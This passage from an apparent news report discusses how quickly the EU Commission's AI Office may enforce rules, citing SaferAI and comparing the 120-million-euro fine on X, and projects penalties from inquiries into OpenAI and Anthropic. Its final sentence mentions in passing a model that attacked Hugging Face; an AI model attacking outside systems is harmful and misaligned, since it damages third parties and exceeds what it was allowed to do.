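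How firmly the Commission acts in the coming months will affect all of these arguments. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that called for early enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months, which end by early February 2027, would probably set the pattern for enforcement for years. Christoph compares the AI Office with the Commission's enforcement of its law on large online platforms, where investigators quickly opened a case against Musk's social network X but imposed no fines in the first year. The Commission first fined X in December 2025, two years after the case began, and the fine was 120 million euros. At that speed, a penalty from the inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic would come in late 2028, several generations of models after the one that attacked Hugging Face.
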